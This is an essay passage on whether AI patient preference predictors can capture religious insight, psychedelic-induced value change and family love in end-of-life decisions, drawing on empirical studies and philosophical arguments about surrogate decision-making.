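When the engineer says he can't put it into words, he may mean that he can't describe what the experience was like, or that he can't state what it taught him. Or he may mean something stronger, that nobody could describe how it affects his choices. People tend to treat these claims as one, but only the last would prevent a model from predicting his choices.

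Indescribable experiences are common, and we can often predict how people will respond to them. Nobody can explain the smell of coffee to a person who has never smelled it, yet a café owner can forecast how many cups she will sell on Monday. She needs to know how people behave when they smell coffee, which doesn't require conveying the smell.

A lesson that can't be stated need not prevent prediction either. Maimonides, the medieval Jewish philosopher, held that people can say only what God is not. He also wrote a 14-book code of Jewish law that details what believers should eat, when they should rest and how they should mourn. Someone could use the code to predict a follower's conduct very well, whatever the follower thought about describing God.

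The claim about choices is different because a model's output is a choice. The observable sign the model needs could be the engineer's report that something happened to him, or his behavior since. If his insight affected his choices in a way that followed no pattern anyone could describe or learn from examples, a model would have nothing to use. But "he now refuses the ventilator" describes an effect on a choice, so the claim is hard to defend in general.

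More plausibly, his insight would let him recognise the right choice in each situation as it arose, even though he couldn't give a rule for what he would refuse. A model could then learn from examples of his choices, as face-recognition programs learn from examples of faces, if he lived long enough to provide them. But he had two days and made no treatment decisions, so the model would lack data even if he could describe the experience well.

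Psychologists have even scored ineffability numerically. *Secular Mysticism*, a history of religion in psychedelic research, traces the practice to the Good Friday Experiment of 1962. Walter Pahnke, a graduate student at Harvard, gave 20 Protestant divinity students either psilocybin (the active drug in magic mushrooms) or a placebo in a chapel, where they listened to a sermon. His study led to a questionnaire with categories similar to James's, and researchers still use versions of it to rate how far an experience was beyond words.

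These ratings can have some predictive value. In *Characterization and prediction of acute and sustained response to psychedelic psilocybin* (2019), Smigielski, Kometer and colleagues gave people psilocybin or a placebo at a mindfulness retreat and followed up four months later. Ratings of ineffability accounted for about 17% of the variation in how much people said their search for meaning had grown, and ratings of sacredness for another 11%. Participants rated both the experience and the later change themselves, so part of the link could come from people who rate everything highly. Still, the researchers could predict some of the reported change without anyone describing the experience.

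People can often also describe plainly what changed afterwards. Participants interviewed for *The phenomenology of psilocybin* (2025) said they had become less materialistic or more empathetic, and one had moved towards a vegan diet. Someone cooking for that participant could accommodate the change in diet without knowing anything about the experience behind it.

### Discovering a value or acquiring a taste

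The engineer says that for years he was wrong about what mattered, not that his tastes have changed. Similarly, one man might stop drinking coffee because he no longer likes it, and another because he has learned that it is damaging his heart. They behave the same way, but only the second thinks he used to be mistaken.

A preference model would represent both men identically. If the utility of comfort care for the engineer was 1.5 lower than that of ventilation before his experience and 1.5 higher afterwards, the logistic rule raises the probability that he would choose comfort care from 18% to 82%. The figures would be the same whether he had perceived a truth, acquired a taste or suffered a small stroke that altered his personality. Kanwal and Tran's formula does keep beliefs separate from preferences, but a modeller would still have to decide whether to count a belief about what is worth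 wanting as a belief, as the engineer would want, or as a preference.

Whether he is right to do so depends partly on whether there was anything for him to discover. Realists about value hold that some things matter whatever anybody wants, and many religious realists think that people can come to perceive this. The philosopher Richard Swinburne defends a principle of credulity, under which things are probably as they seem unless there is a special reason for doubt. People trust their eyesight without first proving it reliable, and Swinburne argues that religious experience deserves the same initial trust, though evidence of drugs, delirium or error could remove it.

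If the engineer has learned something, it would be a mistake to give weight to both his earlier and later selves, as Pettigrew's method does. A traveller who guessed that a bridge was open and then found it closed shouldn't average the two opinions. A realist would also say that a P4 trained on the old letters was reproducing an error he had corrected, even if it matched the letters faithfully.

Sceptics answer that feeling you have discovered a truth is poor evidence that you have. The physician Oliver Wendell Holmes once inhaled ether and felt that he had grasped the truth underlying all human experience. He wrote it down, and when his head cleared he read, "A strong smell of turpentine prevails throughout." People from different religions also come away from such experiences with convictions that can't all be true and that often fit what they had already been taught. Some sceptics deny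 that there are any facts about value to perceive. They think the engineer has only changed what he wants, though they can still think his doctors should respect the change.

James took a position between these. He thought that mystical states usually, and rightly, have authority for the people who have them, but that outsiders have no duty to accept what they reveal. This suits substituted judgement rather well. The engineer's daughter may be an atheist, but when she speaks for him she has to ask what he would decide in light of what he believed that night, whether or not it was true.

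She may still have to ask what caused it. If he was feverish or short of oxygen, she could reasonably doubt that the remark expressed a settled judgement. Some religious beliefs are also partly about the illness itself. Suppose one patient accepts a ventilator because she expects God to cure her, and another accepts one because she thinks every day of life is sacred. Only the first is relying on a prognosis, so a month without improvement may change her mind but gives the second no reason to change hers.

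### Religious patients and intensive care

Studies of seriously ill patients give some idea of how much a record of religion can help with prediction. In the best known, *Religious coping and use of intensive life-prolonging care near death*, Phelps, Maciejewski and colleagues (2009) interviewed 345 Americans with advanced cancer and followed them until they died, typically about four months later. A short questionnaire measured positive religious coping, such as seeking God's love and care during the illness. In the last week of life, 13.6% of patients with high scores received intensive life-prolonging care (ventilation or resuscitation), compared with 4.2% of those with low scores.

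After adjustment for age and race, the high scorers had 2.9 times the low scorers' odds of receiving intensive care (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 7.35). The interval is wide because few patients in either group received intensive care, probably about 24 of the high scorers and seven of the low scorers. Over 86% of the high scorers died without it, so the best guess for any one patient was "no intensive care", whatever the score.

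The result also concerns the care patients received, which may differ from what they wanted. Phelps and colleagues also adjusted for whether patients had said they wanted doctors to do everything possible and whether they had planned their care in advance, and the odds ratio stayed at 2.9. So the patients' earlier answers about treatment don't seem to explain the difference, unless the question was too crude or their wishes changed over those last months.

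In *Coping with Religious Coping*, a commentary on the study, Brothers (2009) complains that the questionnaire measures how religion helps individuals cope with stress but leaves out their morality, their communities and what their faith means to them. It does not distinguish between a woman who expects a miracle, one who believes that only God may choose the hour of her death, and one who prays for courage. He suggests that a high score is mainly a sign of belief in God, that this belief leads patients to ask for more treatment, openly or implicitly, and that doctors are reluctant to refuse. This is plausible, but it does not fit well with the finding that stated wishes made no difference to the odds ratio.

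A follow-up from the same research project gives more reason to doubt that patients' wishes explain the aggressive care. In *Provision of Spiritual Support to Patients With Advanced Cancer by Religious Communities*, Balboni, Balboni and colleagues (2013) asked 343 patients how well their clergy and congregations were meeting their spiritual needs. Patients with strong support had 2.6 times the odds of aggressive care in their last week and 5.2 times the odds of dying in intensive care. But they were about as likely as patients with less support to have said they preferred aggressive treatment (24% against 26%). They were also more likely to know that they were terminally ill (53% against 37%), so denial doesn't seem to explain the difference either.

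Among patients with strong support from a congregation, those who also received spiritual support from the medical team had about a quarter of the odds of aggressive care, and those who had discussed the end of life with a doctor had about an eighth. Patients weren't assigned to these conversations at random, so other differences between them may explain these results. But if the conversations do affect treatment decisions, a P4 trained on those decisions in health records could learn that members of a certain church want ventilators, when in fact nobody had talked to them about the alternatives.

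Researchers who ask about preferences directly do find a difference. In *Association Between Self-reported Importance of Religious or Spiritual Beliefs and End-of-Life Care*, a survey of people on dialysis, 42.6% of those who said it was definitely true that their beliefs were important would want mechanical ventilation, compared with 27.9% of those who said it was definitely not true. These estimates are adjusted for age, health and other characteristics. In a logistic model, that gap corresponds to about 0.65 on the utility scale, which is not far from the invented 0.5 that the demographic model in the earlier example subtracted for religion. A P3 should include the importance of these beliefs as a predictor. But fewer than half of even the most religious group wanted ventilation, so it would shift a prediction without coming close to deciding it.

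The devout group was also more likely to prefer sharing decisions (about 42%, compared with 24% of the least religious group). For some of these patients, predicting which treatment they would choose would answer only part of what they would want their doctors to ask.

More recent evidence has not made the picture much clearer. *Spirituality and Religiosity in End-of-Life Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units* (Apostolakis, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2026) screened 520 papers and included eight, among them the study of congregations. It reports that greater religiosity was consistently linked with a preference for aggressive treatment, but its table bases this on two studies. One of those measured the religiosity of whole countries, which says little about individual patients. Four of the eight studies surveyed doctors or nurses instead of patients. In interviews with 46 surrogates, belief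 that God was in control delayed the withdrawal of treatment in some cases and helped families to accept death in others. A variable for "believes God is in control" could therefore have an average effect near zero even if the belief mattered greatly to each family.

### Experiments with psilocybin

The studies of cancer patients measured faith that people already had. To study a sudden insight, researchers need a way to bring one about, and psilocybin often produces experiences that people rate as mystical.

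In an influential 2006 experiment, Roland Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University gave 30 volunteers who had never taken a hallucinogen psilocybin in one session and methylphenidate, a stimulant, in another for comparison. *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects* (Schmid and Liechti, 2018) describes the study's design. All the volunteers took part in religious or spiritual activities at least occasionally, and more than half did so daily. Staff spent eight hours preparing them and told them that the session could increase their awareness and insight. At least some of this probably affected what the volunteers reported afterwards.

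In *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026) analysed a trial with a stricter design. The researchers randomly assigned 89 healthy adults to 10 mg of psilocybin, 25 mg, or a placebo. After eight and 85 days, participants rated how much their values had changed since the session, scoring 50 items from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased). At day 85, the average change was 0.49 in the 10 mg group and 0.47 in the 25 mg group, compared with 0.10 in the placebo group. Participants who had taken psilocybin said they appreciated life more, accepted themselves more and cared more about others.

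The participants also reported becoming more spiritual but not more religious. The P3's two questions about religion could miss this change, because someone who changed in this way might answer both as before.

The trial also provides a small test of whether such changes can be predicted. Age, sex and previous use of psilocybin did not significantly predict the overall change in values among people who took the drug. The best predictor was how they rated "oceanic boundlessness", a blissful sense of unity with everything, on the day they took it. This rating's correlation with the overall change was 0.51 after eight days but only 0.31 after 85, when it accounted for about 9% of the variation. A P4 would have far more to go on than three facts about a person, but so far the results fit James's idea that the change comes from the experience more than from anything in the person's record.

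But the participants may not have changed as much as they said. Most people can tell whether they have taken psilocybin or a starch placebo, so the blinding probably failed, and over a third had taken psilocybin before and may have had firm ideas about what it does. The scale asks people to judge in retrospect how much they have changed, and nobody has validated it for psychedelic experiences. When the same participants filled in questionnaires on empathy and social responsibility before and after the session, the groups didn't differ. People can sincerely report that a revelation made them care more about others without answering questions about others any differently. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues acknowledge that the discrepancy casts doubt on the scale.

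*Effects of Psilocybin on Religious and Spiritual Attitudes and Behaviors in Clergy* (Griffiths, Jesse and colleagues, 2025) studied clergy from several world religions who already had strong commitments but had never taken a psychedelic. Particle News' *Psilocybin Sessions Enhance Clergy Spirituality and Leadership Effectiveness* reports that there were 29 participants. Each could have two psilocybin sessions, and a comparison group waited six months for theirs. Technology Networks' *Psilocybin Enhances Religious Practices in Clergy* reports that 96% rated at least one session among the five most spiritually significant experiences of their lives. Those who had taken the drug reported more improvement in their religious practice and their attitudes to their own religion than those still waiting.

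If these reports are accurate, the insight seems mostly to have strengthened commitments the clergy already had. A model trained on their old sermons might still predict them quite well. But we can't infer from this sample what a typical believer would experience. Nautilus' *Clergy Blown Away by Psilocybin* points out that the recruitment adverts may have encouraged participants to see the sessions as sacred, and that many volunteers were already thinking of leaving their profession. Most volunteers were white, male and Christian. The waiting group also knew they had not yet had the drug.

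Trials with cancer patients come closer to the engineer's situation. In *Rapid and sustained symptom reduction following psilocybin treatment for anxiety and depression* (2016), Ross, Bossis and colleagues compared psilocybin with niacin, a vitamin that causes flushing. Two weeks after the first dose, the psilocybin group felt less hopeless and reported better spiritual well-being, but their anxiety about death had not fallen significantly. About six months after the second dose, scores on a broader measure of attitudes to death had improved. By then the niacin group had taken psilocybin too, so the researchers had to compare the final scores with the niacin group's scores from months earlier.

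The choice of questionnaire can also determine which insights count. Another cancer trial from 2016, *Psilocybin produces substantial and sustained decreases in depression and anxiety*, used three measures of spirituality, one of which was a 12-item scale of how closely a person's priorities match those of mainline Protestant churches. A patient whose session drew her towards Buddhism could have scored lower on that scale even if the session was the most important experience of her life.

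None of these trials appears to have included a question about whether participants would want a ventilator or a feeding tube. Researchers could easily add one, before the session and again several months later. Comparing the answers would show whether an experience that people call life-changing also affects the decisions that a P3 or P4 would have to predict.

### Facing death as a source of insight

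People may also gain insight without a drug or a vision, by thinking hard about their own death. Zachary Daus, a philosopher at Monash University, argues that preference models could take away occasions to do this. *Personalised patient preference predictors, being-towards-death, and human autonomy* (Daus, 2025) draws on Søren Kierkegaard and Martin Heidegger. Death is certain, can come at any time, and ends every project and relationship that gives a life meaning, and nobody can die in another person's place. Heidegger called the attitude of someone who takes this seriously "being-towards-death".

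The argument then goes as follows:

1. People who face death in this way are better able to judge which of their projects and relationships are worth having.
2. Writing an advance directive encourages them to face it, because they have to ask which activities they could not bear to lose.
3. Acting as a surrogate encourages a relative to face death on the patient's behalf, and perhaps then to think about his own life.
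4. The P4's designers want to make both tasks easier.
5. If patients and relatives leave these tasks to the P4, they may lose an occasion to find out what matters to them.

Daus adds that this would weaken the claim that a P4 respects autonomy. In the abstract for the same talk, he argues that autonomy is valuable partly because it lets people live with integrity, by working out which of their preferences are more worth having. A model could correctly predict all of a person's preferences without making them any better at working this out. He presents this as a risk that designers should weigh against the benefits, and does not call for a ban.

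A defender of the P4 could accept that facing death is valuable but deny that the tool prevents people from doing so. Most US adults never write an advance directive, so for them a P4 would not replace deep reflection on death. Its questionnaires might even prompt some reflection, and a woman who read its prediction that she would refuse a feeding tube might think about that choice for the first time, especially if she was sure the prediction was wrong.

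The defender has a stronger argument when a surrogate makes the decision. A husband may well learn something about life by deciding whether his wife should stay on a ventilator, but that is a poor reason to withhold a prediction if it would make her more likely to get the care she would have chosen. Many surrogates find these decisions distressing, and distress does not reliably make people wiser.

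Daus's worry about advance directives holds up better against this. He imagines a consent form with a box that lets patients leave all the decisions to the model. Many people would tick it, partly to avoid unpleasant thoughts. Designers could reduce the risk by showing patients the model's predictions and asking them to agree or object, but that would bring back some of the burden the model was meant to remove. Nobody has tested how much people learn about their priorities by writing a directive. Researchers could randomly assign people to write one unaided or to correct a model's draft, then ask both groups a year later whether they had changed how they live.

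The argument also holds only if thinking about death reveals what matters to people. It might instead create new preferences or frighten people into different ones. Heidegger's version also treats death as final. A Christian who expects to rise again can follow Kierkegaard's advice to think about the grave, but would think Heidegger was wrong about what death is.

### What chaplains would keep for people

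Hospital chaplains help patients with questions like these. In *Artificial Intelligence in Spiritual Care*, Winiger, Smith and colleagues (2026) asked chaplains, their managers and scholars of religion and technology what AI should and shouldn't do in this work. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered, and then answer again. The first round had 102 participants and the second had 83.

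Of the panel, 96.3% wanted to limit AI's role in ethical and moral decisions, and 94.9% agreed that AI should only be a support tool, with a human bearing final responsibility. A smaller majority, 86.8%, agreed that AI must not perform sacraments or lead rituals. These limits would allow a P4 to advise a surrogate but not to make the decision.

The experts agreed much less about the reasons. Only 70.8% thought that religious rituals performed by AI are invalid or inappropriate, and opinions varied too widely to count as a consensus. 40.8% thought that ethical decisions should rest with religious authorities. Winiger and colleagues compare this to what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree about what to do without agreeing why. For example, one chaplain may support a rule because they think machines lack souls, and another because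 they think machines make too many mistakes. The second chaplain might drop the rule if the machines improved.

Some of the panel's answers are also in tension. While 94.9% said that human presence gives spiritual care a depth that AI can't replicate, 60.3% said that people should judge such care by its benefit to the patient and not by whether the caregiver is human. Almost all (97.5%) expected future AI to be able to reveal patterns in what patients say about suffering, mortality and sacredness. A P4 would need to do something similar with the engineer's letters, so these experts evidently didn't think that spiritual matters are entirely inaccessible to a model.

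The panel included no patients, and most of its members worked in chaplaincy, so they had a professional interest in keeping the work for people. Three of the researchers were also panellists. There were few non-Christians, with four Jewish, three Muslim and three Buddhist members in the first round. Support for the idea that AI might one day take over some spiritual care tasks rose from 53.9% to 80% between rounds, after members had seen one another's answers.

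About 74% of the panel thought that AI can already help patients write advance directives, farewell letters and life reviews. Daus would probably ask whether the patient still does the thinking. A program that drafts a dying man's farewell letter from his old emails may leave him nothing to do but sign it, whereas asking him what he is proudest of, and waiting while he works out an answer, gives him a chance to reflect.

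## Family love and its influence on decisions

Love of family is the last of Bishop's examples of what a model leaves out. Unlike a revelation, it usually lasts for decades, and other people can see much of it. Whether a model can account for it depends on the family's role in the decision, and the family may have several roles at once.

Consider a widow of 74 with severe pneumonia on top of an incurable lung disease. She is unconscious and will almost certainly never breathe again without a ventilator. If her doctors switch to comfort care now, she will die tonight. Her only daughter is flying home and won't land until tomorrow. The family could matter in four ways:

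- As evidence about the patient. The daughter remembers her mother coming home from hospital last year and saying "never again".
- As a cause of what the patient wants. The widow spent a month beside her husband's bed in intensive care, and might think differently about ventilators if she hadn't.
- As part of what the patient values. She may want her daughter to have the chance to say goodbye, for the daughter's sake as well as her own.
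- As a party with a claim of its own. Perhaps the doctors owe the daughter that chance even if her mother wouldn't have minded dying without her.

A model can use the daughter's evidence, and researchers can compare her guesses with the model's. Modellers don't need to treat past influence separately, because what the widow learned at her husband's bedside will show in any later letters or answers. To include the daughter's welfare among the things the widow wants, they have to know how much the widow cares about it. But any claim the daughter has in her own right lies outside a model of her mother's preferences, because even a complete account of what the widow wants doesn't establish what she owes her daughter.

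These roles are hard to separate. If the daughter phones the ward and begs the staff to keep her mother going, she may be reporting her mother's wishes, pleading for herself, or both. Love can also change what relatives choose for each other. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) describes a study of 153 people in romantic relationships, who made hypothetical end-of-life decisions for themselves and for their partners, and predicted what their partners would choose. Participants expected their partners to choose much as they would. But when deciding for a partner, they were more likely to accept a life-saving treatment that might reduce quality of life.

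### When influence becomes pressure

Defenders of relational autonomy hold that people learn to govern themselves, and continue to do so, within relationships, so they reject the idea that the widow's real preferences are the ones she would have if her family had never influenced her. Children learn to have views of their own partly because adults ask what they think, and adults often find out what they want by talking to somebody they trust. A woman who refuses an operation after a long talk with her daughter may be governing herself as fully as a woman who decides alone.

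In some versions, the view is only that relationships build the abilities a person needs to govern herself. In stronger versions, relationships are part of what autonomy is, so a woman whose family never listens to her lacks some autonomy however well she reasons. A letter setting out her considered wishes might then not be enough to show that she was autonomous when she wrote it.

Even so, not all influence is acceptable. Pressure is undue if it works through threats, deception or exhaustion, or if the person agrees because the consequences of refusing would be too severe. A son who tells his mother that he'll stop visiting if she has the operation gives her a reason to refuse it, but doesn't help her work out what she wants.

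Many cases are less clear. Suppose a man of 80 with a failing heart lives with his son, who has given up his job to look after him. The son never complains, but he is plainly tired, and at night the father hears him talking about money on the phone. The father tells his doctor that he wouldn't want a ventilator because "the boy has done enough". Nobody has threatened or deceived him. He may be acting out of love, or he may have come to believe that he has no right to be a burden to anyone.

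The doctor could ask the father whether he would still refuse the ventilator if a paid carer took over. If he says he would then accept it, that doesn't settle the matter, since a father who refused out of love would also change his mind once his son no longer had to care for him. It would be more useful to ask whether he feels able to say he wants the ventilator, and what he thinks would happen if he said so. The doctor could also bring the son into the conversation. If the son says he would gladly keep caring for his father for another year, and the father believes him and still refuses, the refusal looks much more like the father's own.

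A P4 trained on the father's emails would probably predict refusal whether he was acting from love or under pressure, and it might well be right. But if he was under pressure, an accurate prediction would let that pressure keep influencing decisions after nobody could ask him about it.

### How much a daughter's good counts

The mathematics of caring about somebody else is simple. Suppose that, considering only herself, the widow would rate comfort care tonight at 5 and continued ventilation at 3. For her daughter, who is still on the plane, comfort care tonight is worth 1 and ventilation is worth 6. These ratings are invented. If the widow counts each point of her daughter's good as w points of her own, the totals are:

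comfort care = 5 + w

ventilation = 3 + 6w

Comfort care scores 2 − 5w points more than ventilation, so the widow favors ventilation when w exceeds 0.4. Comfort care scores 5.2 to ventilation's 4.2 if w is 0.2, and 5.6 to ventilation's 6.6 if w is 0.6. Under the logistic rule, these one-point differences give her a 73% probability of choosing comfort care in the first case and 27% in the second.

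A formula could therefore represent the effect of family love on a choice, but the problem is finding w, the weight the widow gives her daughter's good. A demographic record shows that she has a daughter, but not how large that weight is. Suppose w is 0.2 for half of the widows with one daughter and 0.6 for the other half. A P3 trained on their answers would predict 50%, which is right for the group as a whole but wrong for every widow in it.

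More detailed records would help a little. The modeller might know how often the two women speak, but a mother can phone every day out of devotion or anxiety. The modeller might learn more from her letters, for example that she once postponed a hip replacement by three weeks so that her daughter could sit her exams in peace. But she still might not accept another day on a ventilator for her daughter's sake.

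The ratings can change too. Once the daughter has arrived and said goodbye, both options might be worth 4 to her. The totals would then be 5 + 4w for comfort care and 3 + 4w for ventilation, so comfort care would lead by 2 whatever the weight. If w is above 0.4, the widow would want ventilation until tomorrow and comfort care after that. A model limited to "ventilation" and "comfort care" would leave out this option, which any nurse on the ward would probably think of.

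The weight may also be settled only in conversation. Suppose the widow had been awake when her daughter rang from the airport, and had said she was tired and ready to go, but agreed to wait when her daughter asked. Perhaps the weight was already above 0.4 and she only then noticed. Or hearing her daughter ask may have raised it, or settled a choice she had been unable to make. If the daughter had instead said, "Don't wait for me, Mum, we said everything at Christmas," that would have changed the daughter's ratings but not the weight.

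If the weight would have been settled only in that conversation, the widow's earlier records don't contain it. The daughter can't have the conversation now, but she knows what she would have said in it, information that a model trained on her mother's emails lacks.

### Who patients want to decide

So far the example has assumed that the widow would want others to follow her ranking, but many patients say they would not want this. In *Patients who want their family and physician to make resuscitation decisions*, Puchalski, Zhong and colleagues (2000) used data from two projects at five US teaching hospitals. Patients had said whether, if they lost capacity, they would want their stated wishes about resuscitation followed or would prefer their family and physician to decide. Of 513 older inpatients, 70.8% preferred family and physician, as did 78.0% of 646 seriously ill inpatients.

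This is awkward for a simple reading of substituted judgement, because a surrogate who carried out these patients' stated wishes about resuscitation would be ignoring their wishes about how to decide. But the patients had only two options, one of which combined the family with the doctor, so we can't tell how many wanted their relatives alone to decide, or wanted something in between.

Patients seem less eager to hand over decisions when they can choose how much control to keep. In *How would terminally ill patients have others make decisions for them* (2007), Sulmasy, Hughes and colleagues interviewed 147 patients with cancer, heart failure or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement). Most wanted to share decisions, and they leaned slightly towards independence from their loved ones. Women and patients with a college education wanted more independence,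 while older patients were more willing to rely on others.

The average degree of control patients chose hardly changed over six months, but only 57% chose the same degree at three months as at the start. The other patients' changes must have roughly cancelled out. Some may have changed their minds and others may just have answered inconsistently, but either way a single answer is a weak basis for predicting how much say a patient would want her family to have.

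Patients seem to want their families to have more say when they can't speak for themselves. Nolan, Narenda and colleagues reported at a nursing research congress that 7% of terminally ill patients would give their family's input more weight than the physician's while they could still take part, compared with 33% if they were too ill to speak for themselves.

Wendler, Wesley and colleagues surveyed 1,169 patients at a specialist hospital for *Do patients want their families or their doctors to make treatment decisions*. Of the 229 who had already named a surrogate, 78.2% wanted that person to decide and 21.8% wanted their doctors to. Of the 822 who had not named one, 66.1% wanted their family to decide. The reason they gave most often was that their loved ones knew which treatments they would want.

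That belief is often mistaken, and it matters how patients would respond if they knew this. A woman who chose her daughter because she expected an accurate guess might welcome a more accurate tool, but she would have no reason to if she chose her out of trust or a wish to have her there. Earp and colleagues write that only 21.8% of patients still give priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know their preferences, and cite a 2022 article by Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler. In Wendler and colleagues' survey, however, 21.8% is the share of patients with a named surrogate who wanted doctors to decide. The match may be a coincidence, but someone may have misreported the figure, so it isn't safe to rely heavily on it.

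In a companion article with the same number of respondents, *Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity*, Rid, Wesley and colleagues (2014) asked which goal would matter most to respondents if they lost capacity. The most common choice, at 38.8%, was getting the treatments they wanted or avoiding those they didn't. Another 20.0% chose sparing their family stress or expense, 14.6% chose having their family help to decide, and a quarter named no single goal. So about 35% put a family-related goal first, nearly as many as put their own treatment first.

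Sparing family members stress can also conflict with involving them, because helping to decide is often what causes the stress. A patient who mainly wants to spare her daughter might be glad to leave more to a predictor, while one who wants her daughter involved might be dismayed to do so. Both would look equally devoted in a survey that measured only how important family was to them.

### Families that decide together

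In the widow's case, the daughter's good counts because the widow cares about it. Some families understand the decision differently. Confucian ethics gives a central place to the duties of parents and children, and families influenced by it may see a grave illness as something that has happened to all of them and that they should deal with together. Yang and colleagues discuss this outlook, often called Confucian familism, in a 2022 paper on shared decision-making near the end of life for people with advanced cancer.

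Suppose a retired teacher in China has incurable lung cancer. His wife and two sons meet the oncologist before he does, and when the oncologist asks him about treatment, he says, "Talk to my sons." He may think that a good father trusts his sons with such a matter, and that a decision made without them would hardly be his. A doctor trained in the United States might instead conclude that he has given up his autonomy or that his sons have taken it from him. The family has not asked what he would choose on his own, so a model's estimate of a 69% probability that he personally would refuse ventilation would not answer their question.

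But a man who is afraid to disagree with his sons might also say "talk to my sons." The distinction between influence and pressure applies in his family as much as in any other, and the oncologist can't tell from his nationality whether his sons are influencing or pressuring him.

Doctors in China also differ on how much say families should have. *Chinese oncologists’ knowledge, attitudes and practice towards palliative care* reports a survey of 138 oncologists. If a patient and his family disagreed, 52.9% would support the patient's wish. If the patient was no longer competent and his family wanted something different from what he had said before, 38.4% would still support his earlier wish. Only 26.8% said they knew what an advance directive was, so many would have no familiar procedure for honouring that wish.

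*The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* recommends repeated discussions with patients and their families. When a patient's intentions are unclear, it proposes that relatives or other surrogates carefully estimate them. This approach treats relatives mainly as a source of evidence about the patient's intentions, much as an American hospital would.

People outside East Asia also make decisions with relatives. *The Complex Dynamics of Decision-Making at the End of Life*, a review of research on intensive care, includes a 2023 survey in which 76.5% of 605 members of the Israeli public supported family involvement. Interviews in *Older patients’ attitudes towards and experiences of patient-physician end-of-life communication* show how much patients vary within Europe. A British man asked his doctor to explain everything to his son, while a Dutch man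 brought up resuscitation himself because he had seen it done in hospital and found it horrible.

Earp and colleagues summarise a response to the P4 by Li and colleagues, who argue that language models for use in China need knowledge adapted to Chinese medicine. That seems sensible for law, language and hospital practice. But a model that assumed every Chinese patient wanted the family to decide would repeat the P3's main weakness, which is predicting the majority's choice for people who disagree with it. It would be better to ask each patient who should decide, and to treat the answer as a preference in its own right.

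### What gives a relative the right to decide

Hospitals rarely need to ask what right a daughter has to decide for her mother. *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates* points out that the question comes up when people disagree about who should be the surrogate or about what the surrogate has decided. The usual answer is that relatives know the patient. If that were the only reason, a model that predicted the patient's choice more accurately than the daughter would have a stronger claim to decide.

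The philosophers Hilde Lindemann and James Lindemann Nelson challenged this answer in 2014, in a response to the P3. Their case goes roughly as follows:

1. Knowing a person well doesn't entail knowing which treatment she would choose.
2. A good decision on her behalf doesn't have to have the same content as the choice she would have made.
3. So a surrogate who would fail a test of prediction hasn't necessarily failed as a surrogate.
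4. The P3 might help surrogates, but it could also hold them to the wrong standard.

The first step is hard to deny. A man can know his wife's jokes, fears and loyalties without knowing whether she would accept dialysis, and she might not know either. The second step is more controversial. One argument for it compares the widow to parents who name a guardian for their children in a will. They choose somebody whose judgement they trust, and they don't usually expect her to pick the school they would have picked. If the widow entrusted herself to her daughter in the same way, the daughter could choose well even if her mother would have chosen differently.

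But if the decision needn't match the patient's choice, we need another way to tell a good surrogate from a bad one. Otherwise a selfish son could claim the same authority as a devoted one. The physician Daniel Sulmasy, who led the study of 147 patients, has proposed a model of "substituted interests" that offers part of an answer. In *Surrogate model focuses on substituted interests*, a trade press report, he says that clinicians too quickly ask what the patient would have wanted, which nobody can answer well. He would rather ask relatives what she is like and what she values, because he thinks they are the experts on that. A son could still describe his mother's values in a way that suited his own finances, but other people who knew her could at least dispute his account.

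Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler's 2022 defense of predictors, as Earp and colleagues report it, separates two possible reasons for leaving the decision to relatives. The first is that relatives have a claim of their own over the patient's treatment. Accepting this would radically change practice in many jurisdictions, which respect the patient's wishes independently of her family's. The second is that the patient wanted her relatives involved, which a hospital can respect by giving them the prediction as an aid.

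The first part of the reply appeals to current practice, which could be mistaken. It does show how much would have to change, since a hospital could then override the widow's known wishes for her daughter's benefit. A more modest claim is that the daughter might be owed a few hours' delay, so long as her mother isn't suffering, without having any right to choose the treatment.

The second part is stronger, because a patient's wish to involve her daughter doesn't require the daughter to decide in ignorance. But that part doesn't fully answer Lindemann and Nelson's argument, which is about the standard for judging the daughter's decision. Even if a prediction is officially only an aid, it could still lead everyone to judge her by whether she agreed with it.

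### Guilt, relief and the burden of proof

Several critics fear that this would also happen on the ward. Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, describe Ms. P, who has been on a ventilator for almost a week with sepsis and whose kidneys are now failing. Her children don't think she would benefit from dialysis, but a P4 predicts that she would want it. The children must decide whether her Facebook posts from three years ago apply to her present state. They know that she liked to seem happy to her friends, and they may have watched her quality of life decline since then.

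In principle, Ms. P's children are free to disagree with the prediction. But Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues think the clinical team might feel bound by it, because courts have given substituted judgement priority over best interests. People struggling with a painful choice are also drawn to a number. Another critic, Rahimzadeh, worries that relatives who disagreed would feel a greater burden of proof.

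Earp and colleagues answer that relatives already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors, and that those who don't want to argue with a prediction can decline to see it. But declining may be hard. If Ms. P had asked for the P4 to be used, Earp and colleagues would make using it the default. Even if she hadn't, a doctor might wonder why her children were refusing information about her wishes. Once the children have seen the result, they can no longer decide without it.

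They also suggest that disagreeing with a prediction could improve a relative's decision. A son who had to explain why he rejected it might notice that he was thinking about money, or about his own fear of losing his mother. They concede that this could also be stressful. Relatives with sound reasons may also find them hard to put into words. Ms. P's daughter, noticing that her mother had stopped asking about the garden, might be sure that she had given up, but feel foolish saying so in response to a percentage.

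A predictor could spare relatives the feeling that the whole decision rests on them. Earp and colleagues give the example of adult children who have always deferred to an authoritarian parent and now have to decide for that parent. Information based on the parent's own words might help them accept the role. But it might also feel like one more order from the parent, especially if they think the prediction is wrong.

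The evidence that predictions would relieve surrogates is indirect. Surrogates who are confident about a patient's wishes find deciding easier, but a probability of 69% may not give them that confidence. The subtitle of *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, the interview study with 26 experienced surrogates, sums up their view as "Good Idea, But I Should Decide How They Are Used". Their approval is some evidence that predictions would help, but they were judging a proposal, and none of them had faced a prediction that contradicted them while deciding for a patient.

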